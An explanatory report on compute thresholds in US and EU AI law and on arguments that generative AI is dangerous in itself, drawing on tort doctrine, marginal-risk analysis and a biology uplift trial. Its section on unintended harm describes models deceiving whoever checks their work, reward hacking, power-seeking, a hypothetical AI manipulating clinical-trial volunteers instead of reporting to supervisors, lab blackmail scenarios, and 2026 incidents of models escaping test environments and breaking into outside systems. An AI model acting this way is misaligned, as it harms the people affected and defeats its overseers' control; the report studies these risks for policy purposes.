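# Compute thresholds in AI regulation and the claim that generative AI is inherently dangerous

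## What is being regulated, and the four possible tests

Generative AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of data and use them to produce text, images, software code and other output. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have placed safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful of these models. They have mostly identified these models by the amount of calculation used to train them. An amount that triggers a legal duty is usually called a compute threshold. This approach assumes that a model can be dangerous before anyone misuses it, and that the amount of calculation is a workable sign of which models are dangerous. Critics dispute both assumptions, and lawmakers have other ways to choose who must comply.

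### From data to deployer

The company or laboratory that builds a model, called the developer, first gathers data such as web pages, books, code and pictures. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. In pre-training, the first large run, computers feed the data through the model in small portions and adjust the parameters after each one, so that the model gets slightly better at predicting, for instance, the next word in a text. The resulting model can serve many purposes, which is why American laws use the term "foundation model" and EU law uses "general-purpose AI model".

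In post-training, which follows pre-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on a smaller set of chosen examples and uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well with human raters or automatic checks. This stage can change a model's abilities out of proportion to the compute it uses. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that improvements made after pre-training can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of pre-training. Those figures predate the very large reinforcement-learning runs of the past two years.

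Before releasing a model, the developer tests it, for example by checking whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Staff may also use it to write code or run experiments while nobody outside the company has access. Lawmakers have begun to treat this internal use as a separate stage. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier-model law, covers assessments of catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their models, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists among his proposals a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is allowed to help build its successors.

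To release a model, a developer usually either keeps the parameters on its own machines and sells access, or publishes them as open weights for anyone to download, run and modify. The deployer is whoever then puts the model to use, such as a bank, a hospital, an employer, or the developer itself when it runs its own chatbot. Deployers seldom use the model alone. Heim and Koessler use "model" for only the parameters and source code, and "system" for everything around them, such as the interface and the connections to other software. The deployer may also fine-tune the model, so what reaches the public can differ a good deal from what the developer tested.

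Regulation could target any of these parties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares several frameworks and notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

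### Counting operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the total number of these steps over the whole of training. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, and multiplying it by running time gives the total, just as multiplying a car's speed by driving time gives the distance covered. In Heim and Koessler's example, an A100, an older Nvidia chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

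The most common compute threshold in American law is 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would take about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take about 116 days. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other chips.

Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so the same 10,000 chips would pass 10^25 in less than twelve days, while 10^27 would take them more than three years. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold in roughly 20 months, and a threshold that only the next generation of models would cross can soon cover every leading model.

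Totals and rates are easy to confuse. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, from September 2024, described the American threshold, which is a total, as 10^26 operations "per second". No existing machine is that fast; it would take a hundred billion chips of the kind just described. Some rules do use rates, though. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold for models as a total and a separate one for computing clusters as a per-second capacity.

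A US export rule of November 2026 also uses a capacity threshold. Suppliers need a licence when they know their chips will give Chinese companies remote access to processing capacity above a set level, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts that level at roughly 760 H100 chips. A cluster of that size would need a little over four years to perform 10^26 operations but only about five months for 10^25. A cap on capacity therefore slows a developer's training but doesn't limit how much it can eventually do.

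### Four ways to decide who must comply

A test based on training compute counts the operations used to train the model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Its provider must evaluate the model and reduce those risks.

A capability test measures what the model can do. For example, InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal for a power to block the training or operation of a model whose abilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

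A developer test is based on characteristics of the company. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, uses criteria that include a valuation above $10 billion, annual spending of more than $500 million on AI research and development, and more than 500 employees working on AI.

A use test depends on what the deployer uses the model for, regardless of the model's size or developer. For example, California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss staff (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

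Regulators can apply the tests at different points in a model's life, and much of the argument between the tests' supporters is about this timing. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, and a company's revenue or headcount is available at any time. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and its uses become clear only after release. Heim and Koessler base much of their case for compute on timing. They concede that capability evaluations track risk more closely, but argue that the first filter has to be easy to measure and available early.

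Lawmakers can also combine tests. A proposed California initiative would regulate companies only if they both met thresholds of scale and controlled AI systems above a capability threshold that a new state commission would set (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). The meaning of "frontier model" also depends on the test used. The phrase ordinarily means one of the most capable models of its time, but in several state laws it means a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

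### Thresholds as screening tests

A threshold works like a medical screening test. It quickly sorts a large population by something easy to measure, in the hope that this correlates with something harder to measure. It can produce false positives, which are harmless models that it catches, leaving their developers to bear costs for no gain in safety, and false negatives, which are dangerous models that it misses.

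To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose developers release 50 models in a year and five of them could do serious harm. A threshold of 10^26 might cover eight models, including four of the dangerous five, which makes four false positives and one false negative. A threshold of 10^25 might cover all five, along with 25 harmless ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by risking more of the other. To reduce both, regulators need a measure that tracks danger more closely than compute does.

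Both errors came up early in the debate over the 10^26 line. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist quoted by ABC News, raised the worry about false positives when he asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model that large. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, defended the line as a way to avoid false positives, because it spared existing models that tests had shown could not cause critical harm. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, pointed to the opposite error, saying that developers were getting more out of smaller models and that widely used products could do harm without reaching the threshold.

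California's legislators knew of that gap when they passed *California SB 53* (2025), whose findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. Yet their amendments to the bill tended to reduce false positives. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they addressed objections partly by raising the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million and by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold.

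How much an error matters depends on the duty the threshold triggers. If a developer only has to notify a regulator, a false positive means some unnecessary paperwork, but if the developer has to halt a release, the harm could be very large. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using a compute threshold to decide which models deserve scrutiny, then closer evaluation to decide what safeguards those models need. Evaluation can clear a harmless model that the threshold caught, but it can't catch a dangerous model that the threshold missed, because no one will be looking at that model. This is a reason to set the threshold fairly low and attach only light duties to it.

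Nobody can count these errors without first defining "dangerous". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill from Anthropic sets the bar for blocking a model at a threat of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A legislator mainly concerned with unfair dismissal or biased lending would define "dangerous" quite differently, and a threshold that works well for one purpose could be useless for the other.

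### Why the claim of inherent danger matters

Much of the law on harmful products and conduct applies after the fact, when an injured person sues or an authority fines a company for what it did. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants this liability to continue alongside any new safety rules. Duties that apply during training, however, bind a developer before there is a deployer, customer or victim. Legislators who impose them therefore need a reason to treat the model itself as a source of danger, much as they treat explosives, whose makers need a licence whatever their customers intend.

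If all the danger came from users' choices, legislators could leave developers alone and regulate conduct, as SB 947 does for employers. There are two arguments for placing earlier duties on developers. The first is that a model puts a harmful ability within reach of anyone who obtains it, though a person must still misuse it. The second is that a model may do harm that nobody asked for, even if it never leaves the developer's premises. California's officials were aware of this second possibility in November 2026, when the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments.

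A person can believe that some models are dangerous in themselves and still think that counting operations is a poor test for finding them. Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote in a 2024 paper that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such compute metrics as a proxy for risk, ABC News reported.

### From the first thresholds to December 2026

In October 2023 President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, set a lower threshold of 10^25. California passed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, and Winshell wrote that industry lobbying had weakened it (*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, 2025). By October 2026 New York and Illinois also had frontier-AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*,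 2026). On 18 November 2026 Governor Newsom released recommendations for baseline standards that would cover all AI companies, with independent testing through training, development and deployment. On 30 November, after Amodei called for federal legislation, the former Trump adviser David Sacks objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 would burden small developers because leading models used about a hundred times more compute, roughly 10^27 FLOP (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). But on 4 December Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

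## The argument that generative AI is dangerous in itself

People who call generative AI dangerous in itself can mean several things. Some mean that it has built-in faults that pass into every product that uses it. Others mean that it has abilities that help attackers as much as honest users, or that it causes harm nobody intended. Some lawyers argue that building the most powerful models belongs in the same legal class as blasting with dynamite. Each claim needs different evidence and covers a different set of models, and a legislator who accepts one has no particular reason to accept the rest.

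### Faults that every product inherits

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it attached many of the duties to "high-risk" uses. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so its developer would have escaped them. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act*, answered that such models "carry inherent risks" of their own. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, released their brief with more than 50 signatories. The argument has three premises:

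1. A developer's choices of data and design leave faults in the model, such as hateful or biased output and memorised personal information.
2. Products that use the model inherit these faults, whatever their purpose.
3. The companies that make the products cannot effectively repair the faults, because they have no access to the training data or the core of the model.

Proponents of this argument conclude that the law must place duties on developers while they are building the model, not only on whoever later applies it.

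The argument is persuasive for leaked data. Gebru and colleagues point to models that memorise and reproduce phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. Reproducing a patient's medical record harms the patient whether it happens in a search engine or a poetry app. The app's maker can filter the output but can't remove the record from the model. Some harm may even occur before a model exists, for instance when a developer collects images through mass surveillance.

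Bias is a harder case. The brief claims that it will cause harm however later companies adapt the model. Yet a prejudice that keeps a job applicant from getting an interview may do little damage in a poem, and an employer can test a screening tool on its own applicants without seeing the training data. The harm from invented facts, another fault that products inherit, also varies with the setting. A made-up court case does far more damage in a legal filing than in a pub quiz.

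The more practical part of the argument is that developers have the data, money and access to repair a fault, and most of their customers don't. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had suggested exempting developers who ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions and had no reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues objected that a standard disclaimer would then shift all responsibility to companies that could do little about the problem. This objection holds even if most of the danger depends on how the AI is used.

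An "inherent" danger here is something like a design defect. Weak brakes make a car dangerous whoever drives it, but the manufacturer can fit better ones, and an AI developer can likewise clean its data or retrain its model. The argument also applies well beyond generative AI. Gebru and colleagues warned against limiting the law to text and image generators, and wanted it to cover statistical models that a buyer could adapt to predict health risks from hospital data or to allocate welfare benefits. Such models can take very little compute to train, so although the argument is a good reason to regulate developers, it gives almost no reason to select them by the amount of compute they use.

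### Abilities that serve good and bad ends alike

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made a different argument, about threats to public safety. The paper's 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In outline:

1. The abilities that make a model useful also serve people who want to do harm, and a developer cannot remove the harmful uses while keeping the good ones.
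2. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what it has built.
3. Abilities spread, and nobody can call them back.

If all this is right, regulators need to deal with the developer before it releases a model, because waiting for the first misuse will be too late.

The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows how closely beneficial and harmful uses can be tied together. He imagines a model that only teaches programming, but does it so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. He also compares three abilities: finding flaws in simple code, finding flaws in sophisticated code, and carrying out a long attack on critical infrastructure without help. Each is more dangerous than the one before, but there is no obvious place to draw a line, and people who defend computer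 systems also need to find flaws.

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, bases the claim that generative AI is unpredictable on developers' admissions that they do not know what their technology can do, for good or ill. The technology can spread through open weights, theft, or other companies catching up. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's statement in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within a year and a half.

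If Clark's forecast is right and other developers will soon have the same ability, holding one developer back delays the danger, which may be valuable, but doesn't remove it. Ramakrishnan adds that once many models can carry out cyberattacks, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers, though he leaves the question open. The argument is therefore strongest for the first models to reach a dangerous ability, but a fixed compute threshold will keep covering later models that add little to what attackers already have.

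The conclusion covers only a few models at any time, as the word "frontier" in the paper's title implies. A simple program that writes bad limericks is also generative AI, but none of the three premises applies to it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reject the inference that a model is dangerous because it has harmful uses. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which it will be used.

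Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails, each tailored to its target using public information. But the email may only mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open the attached file, as thousands of honest office workers do every day. The content of the attachment or web page makes the email criminal, and the model has no access to that content. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, including ordinary marketing.

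The same reasoning applies to other kinds of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a would-be bioterrorist can already find out online how to create a pathogen, and that the hard part is the practical work of getting materials, growing the organism without being killed by it, and spreading it. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are general ones about synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to reliably avoid helping. For disinformation, they cite research finding that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

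None of these cases involves jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules), so the harm could occur even if the safeguards worked perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong where the attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also want the companies that host models to monitor accounts, because an analyst reading hundreds of requests from one customer has much more evidence than a model judging a single request. They want regulators to consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools allow. They were part of a larger group that judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws but substantial for making fake intimate images.

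That judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic said in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws. Marginal risk can change a great deal between model generations, which is a reason to keep measuring what models can do.

The phishing argument is convincing when a person asks a model for one harmless-looking piece of a plan without revealing the rest. It becomes weaker as the model carries out more of the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that society would need early warning of a system able to scan social media profiles, write the phishing email, take over the account, copy out the data and hide the traces. A model doing all of that would have access to the malicious page, and so to the context that the argument assumes is missing. The argument would still apply if a careful criminal divided the work among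 several accounts or models.

Safety and ability are separate questions. The harm done by a thousand tailored emails depends on who sends them and why, but developers can test whether a model is able to write them without knowing either. A legislator could therefore accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about phishing and still require developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, but should not expect training a model to refuse bad requests to solve the problem. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) takes a similar middle position, arguing that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

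Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning is much weaker against the argument about inherited faults. They say that it applies "less strongly" to bias and toxic output, and that it makes sense to study models themselves when people rely on them for legal or medical advice. They also list sexual images of children and memorised copyrighted text as exceptions, because such output is bad however it is used. A leaked medical record seems to belong on the same list.

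### Harm that nobody asked for

A third argument has no criminal in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made the most extreme version in their 2025 book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The International AI Safety Report 2026, the work of a large international group of experts, treats loss of control as one risk of general-purpose AI among several. The basic argument is:

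1. Developers do not write a model's aims into it line by line. They reward good results, and the model acquires whatever tendencies produce them.
2. Rewarding success on long tasks favours strategic planning, and can also favour deceiving whoever checks the work.
3. A sufficiently capable system with such tendencies and access to other software could take harmful steps that neither its developer nor its users wanted.

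Building and running such a system can therefore be dangerous even if nobody misuses it and the developer never puts it on sale.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives a small-scale example. A drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part instead of reporting the problem to its supervisors, and some participants suffer terrible side effects. The company wanted the trial to succeed, and the developer wanted an honest assistant, so the harm did not result from anyone's plan to do wrong.

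Ramakrishnan finds the theoretical case for the second premise compelling and notes that developers have seen deceptive behaviour in models they use internally. He adds that researchers disagree about what the laboratory experiments show. An experiment that sets up an artificial situation in which blackmail is the obvious next step may show little about how often a model would use blackmail in other situations.

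Yudkowsky and Soares need three further premises to reach their conclusion: AI systems will far surpass human beings, training will normally produce aims incompatible with human survival, and there will be no chance to correct the first serious mistake. Many people who reject one of these premises can still accept that a system with wide access will sometimes do serious damage, which is enough to justify secure testing and close monitoring. Justifying a ban on further development would require a claim much closer to the book's conclusion.

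Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not cover this claim in its original form. They say their essay is mainly about misuse, and they don't fully analyze accidents or reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. The phishing example works because a person has information that the model lacks. In accidents and reward hacking, the harmful step comes from the system itself, and more information about the setting wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

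A weaker form of the objection does apply, because the danger depends partly on a model's surroundings. A model can't send money or break into a network unless someone has connected it to a bank account or a computer. But this doesn't justify leaving the developer unregulated, because the developer creates those surroundings in early testing, and a system that is good at finding security flaws may get through the barriers around it.

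On this argument, the danger also depends on the kind of training, as well as the amount. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which Ramakrishnan quotes, mentions a worry that some complex forms of reinforcement learning might directly encourage a model to seek power. The company said it was not then using the very long or real-world tasks most likely to have that effect. Two models trained with the same amount of compute could therefore have quite different tendencies. The argument applies most strongly to models that can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, which are a much smaller group than generative AI as a whole.

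### Abnormally dangerous activities

In American law, a person who injures someone usually has to pay only if he was negligent, meaning that he failed to take reasonable care. For a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, courts apply strict liability, and he has to pay however careful he was. Lawyers call these activities abnormally dangerous or ultrahazardous. This is probably the closest the law comes to treating something as dangerous in itself. Applied to AI, the argument is:

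1. Anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the harm it causes, even without fault.
2. An activity is abnormally dangerous if a highly significant risk remains after everyone has taken reasonable care, and if the activity is not in common use.
3. Training and deploying the most capable AI models meets both conditions.

Their developers should then pay for the resulting harm without anyone having to prove negligence.

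The second premise comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, in the text that Lewis & Clark Law School gives its students. The Restatements, written by the American Law Institute, summarize American case law, and judges often follow them although they are not binding. Under the longer test in section 520 of the older Restatement (Second), a court considers six factors: how likely harm is, how great it would be, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

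Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, describes how two courts applied these factors to the same accident and disagreed. In January 1979, a railway tank car leaked four thousand gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a rail yard near Chicago. The clean-up cost almost $1 million. The trial judge gave most weight to the yard's location next to a residential area and held the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical strictly liable. On appeal, Judge Richard Posner first considered whether care could prevent such leaks. He reasoned that carelessness had caused this one and that a well-maintained tank car would hardly ever leak. Because ordinary negligence law could deal with carelessness, he concluded that shipping the chemical was not abnormally dangerous, however poisonous it was.

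Posner's contrasting example was an 1822 case in which a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden. Ballooning was then so primitive that no amount of care could ensure a safe landing. The balloonist could reduce the risk only by flying somewhere else or flying less, and strict liability gave him a reason to do so.

Weil, a law professor and the main advocate of strict liability for AI, thinks that frontier AI is more like the balloon. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably safe, so a developer could follow every best practice and still release one that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. A court applying negligence law would probably ask only whether the developer had taken the usual precautions. Weil compares this to a case where a driver runs someone over in a large SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether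 he needed such a large car.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) bases his argument on the break-ins of July 2026, when OpenAI's models got into the systems of Hugging Face and other services during testing. But by his own account, OpenAI was testing an advanced model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. That sounds more like carelessness, as with a badly maintained tank car. Harm despite excellent precautions would be much better evidence that AI is abnormally dangerous.

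Almost everyone in this debate agrees that the harm could be enormous. How likely it is is a matter of judgement, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes. Weil thinks the evidence supports the view that reasonable care may leave a "highly significant" risk of catastrophe, but he expects courts to find the question controversial.

He is more confident that training frontier models is not in common use, because it takes enormous computing resources. In the Chicago case, the trial judge likewise counted how many people shipped the chemical and ignored how often they did so. On that approach, training the leading models is uncommon because only a few companies do it, even though millions of people use chatbots. Compute is used in this argument only as evidence that the activity is rare, not that it is dangerous. Ramakrishnan expects the activity to become less rare as more developers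 build highly capable models. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous, so the claim might fail just as dangerous models became widespread.

Whether the place is suitable matters less for software, which can run almost anywhere. The nearest equivalent may be the difference between testing a model's hacking skills on isolated machines and on machines that can reach the internet.

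Ramakrishnan's strongest objection concerns the value of the activity. He argues that a developer under strict liability bears all the costs of its model, while many of the benefits go to other people. For example, a medical chatbot might suggest a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. If the developer had to pay for every such error, it might make the chatbot say much less than patients and doctors would want. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the benefits separately, and that liability will slow a developer only when the expected harm is nearly as large as the benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the incentive in particular cases. Even a generously funded company would still rather have its model refuse to write a piece of code than pay for the harm caused by the one customer who abuses it.

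That reply is strong for everyday harms but weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, because there would be far fewer abilities that developers had reason to restrict. Ramakrishnan objects that under a narrower rule, courts would struggle to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous and would end up weighing risks against benefits, much as they do in negligence cases.

In any case, the doctrine is a poor fit for misuse. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods strictly liable for what buyers do with them. For guns, the Restatement (Third) attributes the danger to improper use, not to the sale. Narayanan and Kapoor say something similar about models. The doctrine fits harm from a developer's own experiments better, since no customer comes between the activity and the injury. It also covers only physical harm, which excludes bias,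 leaked data and, as Porcaro admits, most of the damage from hacking.

Weil writes that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a "substantial doctrinal innovation", though one consistent with the reasons for the category. He also thinks strict liability would not be enough by itself, because nobody could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. He would therefore let courts impose extra damages for near misses, meaning smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. If there were 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, these payments could account for harms up to 1,000 times what a company could insure. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the payments would probably be too small to change a developer's behaviour.

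Legislators can settle the matter by statute. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) declares frontier AI development ultrahazardous, but only when a model causes catastrophic harm, which includes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and capable of causing such harm. It exempts deployers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights stays liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes.

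Once a model has helped to kill 100 people, an early screen is no longer needed, and the compute threshold can only excuse developers whose models fall below it. If Sam McCandlish's figures are right, it would excuse Anthropic for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Companies can still use the threshold to determine in advance whether they need insurance, which is useful. Weil's own proposal, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), would instead make the required insurance increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

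### Generative and highly capable models

"Generative" describes the form of a model's output, which doesn't determine how dangerous the model is. A small program that writes birthday verses is generative and almost harmless, while a model that only steers a car can kill a pedestrian even though it doesn't generate content in the ordinary sense.

Sometimes producing the content is itself the harm, as with sexual images of children. A model can do this without being highly capable in other ways, and some image generators run on a home computer. But there are fewer such cases than one might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor at first gave intimate images made without the subject's consent as another example, then withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model has no information showing whether the person agreed. They still think a developer can reasonably block all intimate images, because this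 would affect legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would.

For the most serious dangers, generated content matters mainly because it can be used to act. When a developer connects a language model to other software, some of the text the model produces consists of commands that the software carries out. The damage then depends on what the commands do and how well the model can choose a long series of them. The Future of Life Institute (2023) made a related point during the EU's negotiations over the AI Act, when it urged lawmakers to look beyond ChatGPT to systems that can act, for example by creating dangerous chemicals, or that can plan over longer periods.

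A law covering all generative AI would therefore burden the maker of the verse-writing program without improving safety. The main compute-threshold laws mostly avoid this by covering only the largest general-purpose models. But a model's generality is only a rough guide to danger, because the broad training that lets it write essays may or may not make it good at hacking into a power station.

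## What studies and incidents show about the source of harm

Evidence can partly settle whether danger comes from a model or from the people and equipment around it. Researchers have run experiments in which some people attempt a difficult task with AI models while others have only the internet. In 2026, some models under test also broke into the systems of outside organisations. The experiments concern deliberate misuse, while the break-ins were accidents, so reassuring evidence about one does not address the other.

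### What a model adds

A chatbot that explains how anthrax spreads poses little marginal risk if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a six-step procedure for judging the misuse of open-weight models. The procedure lay behind the group's contrasting verdicts on software flaws (low marginal risk) and fake intimate images (substantial):

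| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for weaknesses to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | People have long done this with Photoshop, and one earlier bot made over 100,000 images |
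| 3. Describe existing defences | Companies layer their security and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on home devices |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | The group knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model | Open models let non-experts target a particular person, and victims have suffered |
| 5. Ask how easily defences can adapt | Defenders can use the same models, with better access to their own systems | Nobody can recall the models, though platforms can act against specially adapted versions |
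| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models do not upset the balance | People will go on misusing existing models even if future ones have good safeguards |

Much of the difference between the two verdicts comes from the fifth step. A company can run a flaw-finding tool on its own software before an attacker does, but an image generator doesn't help the victim of a fake image.

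Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published misuse studies against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

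The result of an evaluation depends partly on what the model is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether the company's Beam model helps novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, does. This is a sensible way to find out whether releasing Beam would increase the risk, but it cannot show whether both models help more than a search engine. If every developer compares its new model only with the last one, the risk can grow substantially in steps that each look negligible. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial had few participants and one marked outlier, and a trial that small could easily miss a large effect.

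Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the procedure's limits. It deals with known kinds of intentional misuse and leaves out unforeseen harms and scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. It also does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks. Although the six steps were not designed for accidents, their central question of what would have happened without the model is still useful for analyzing them.

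### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on whether AI models help novices do biology work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type used as a carrier in gene therapy. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

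Participants received goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. Participants chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a beginner's chances by about three quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to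 roughly 12%. They would have missed a tripling of the odds about one time in four.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks (the three core ones, an introductory exercise and a measurement task). They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Some benefit is therefore more likely than not, but no benefit is quite possible, and a tenfold increase is very unlikely. Modest gains on single tasks could in theory multiply over a sequence of three, but in the same analysis AI made success on the whole core sequence only 1.32 times as likely. They chose to pool the results after the fact, so this analysis deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

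Other results suggested a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But participants who used the models more did no better at that task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, though the group without AI increasingly believed it would have helped them.

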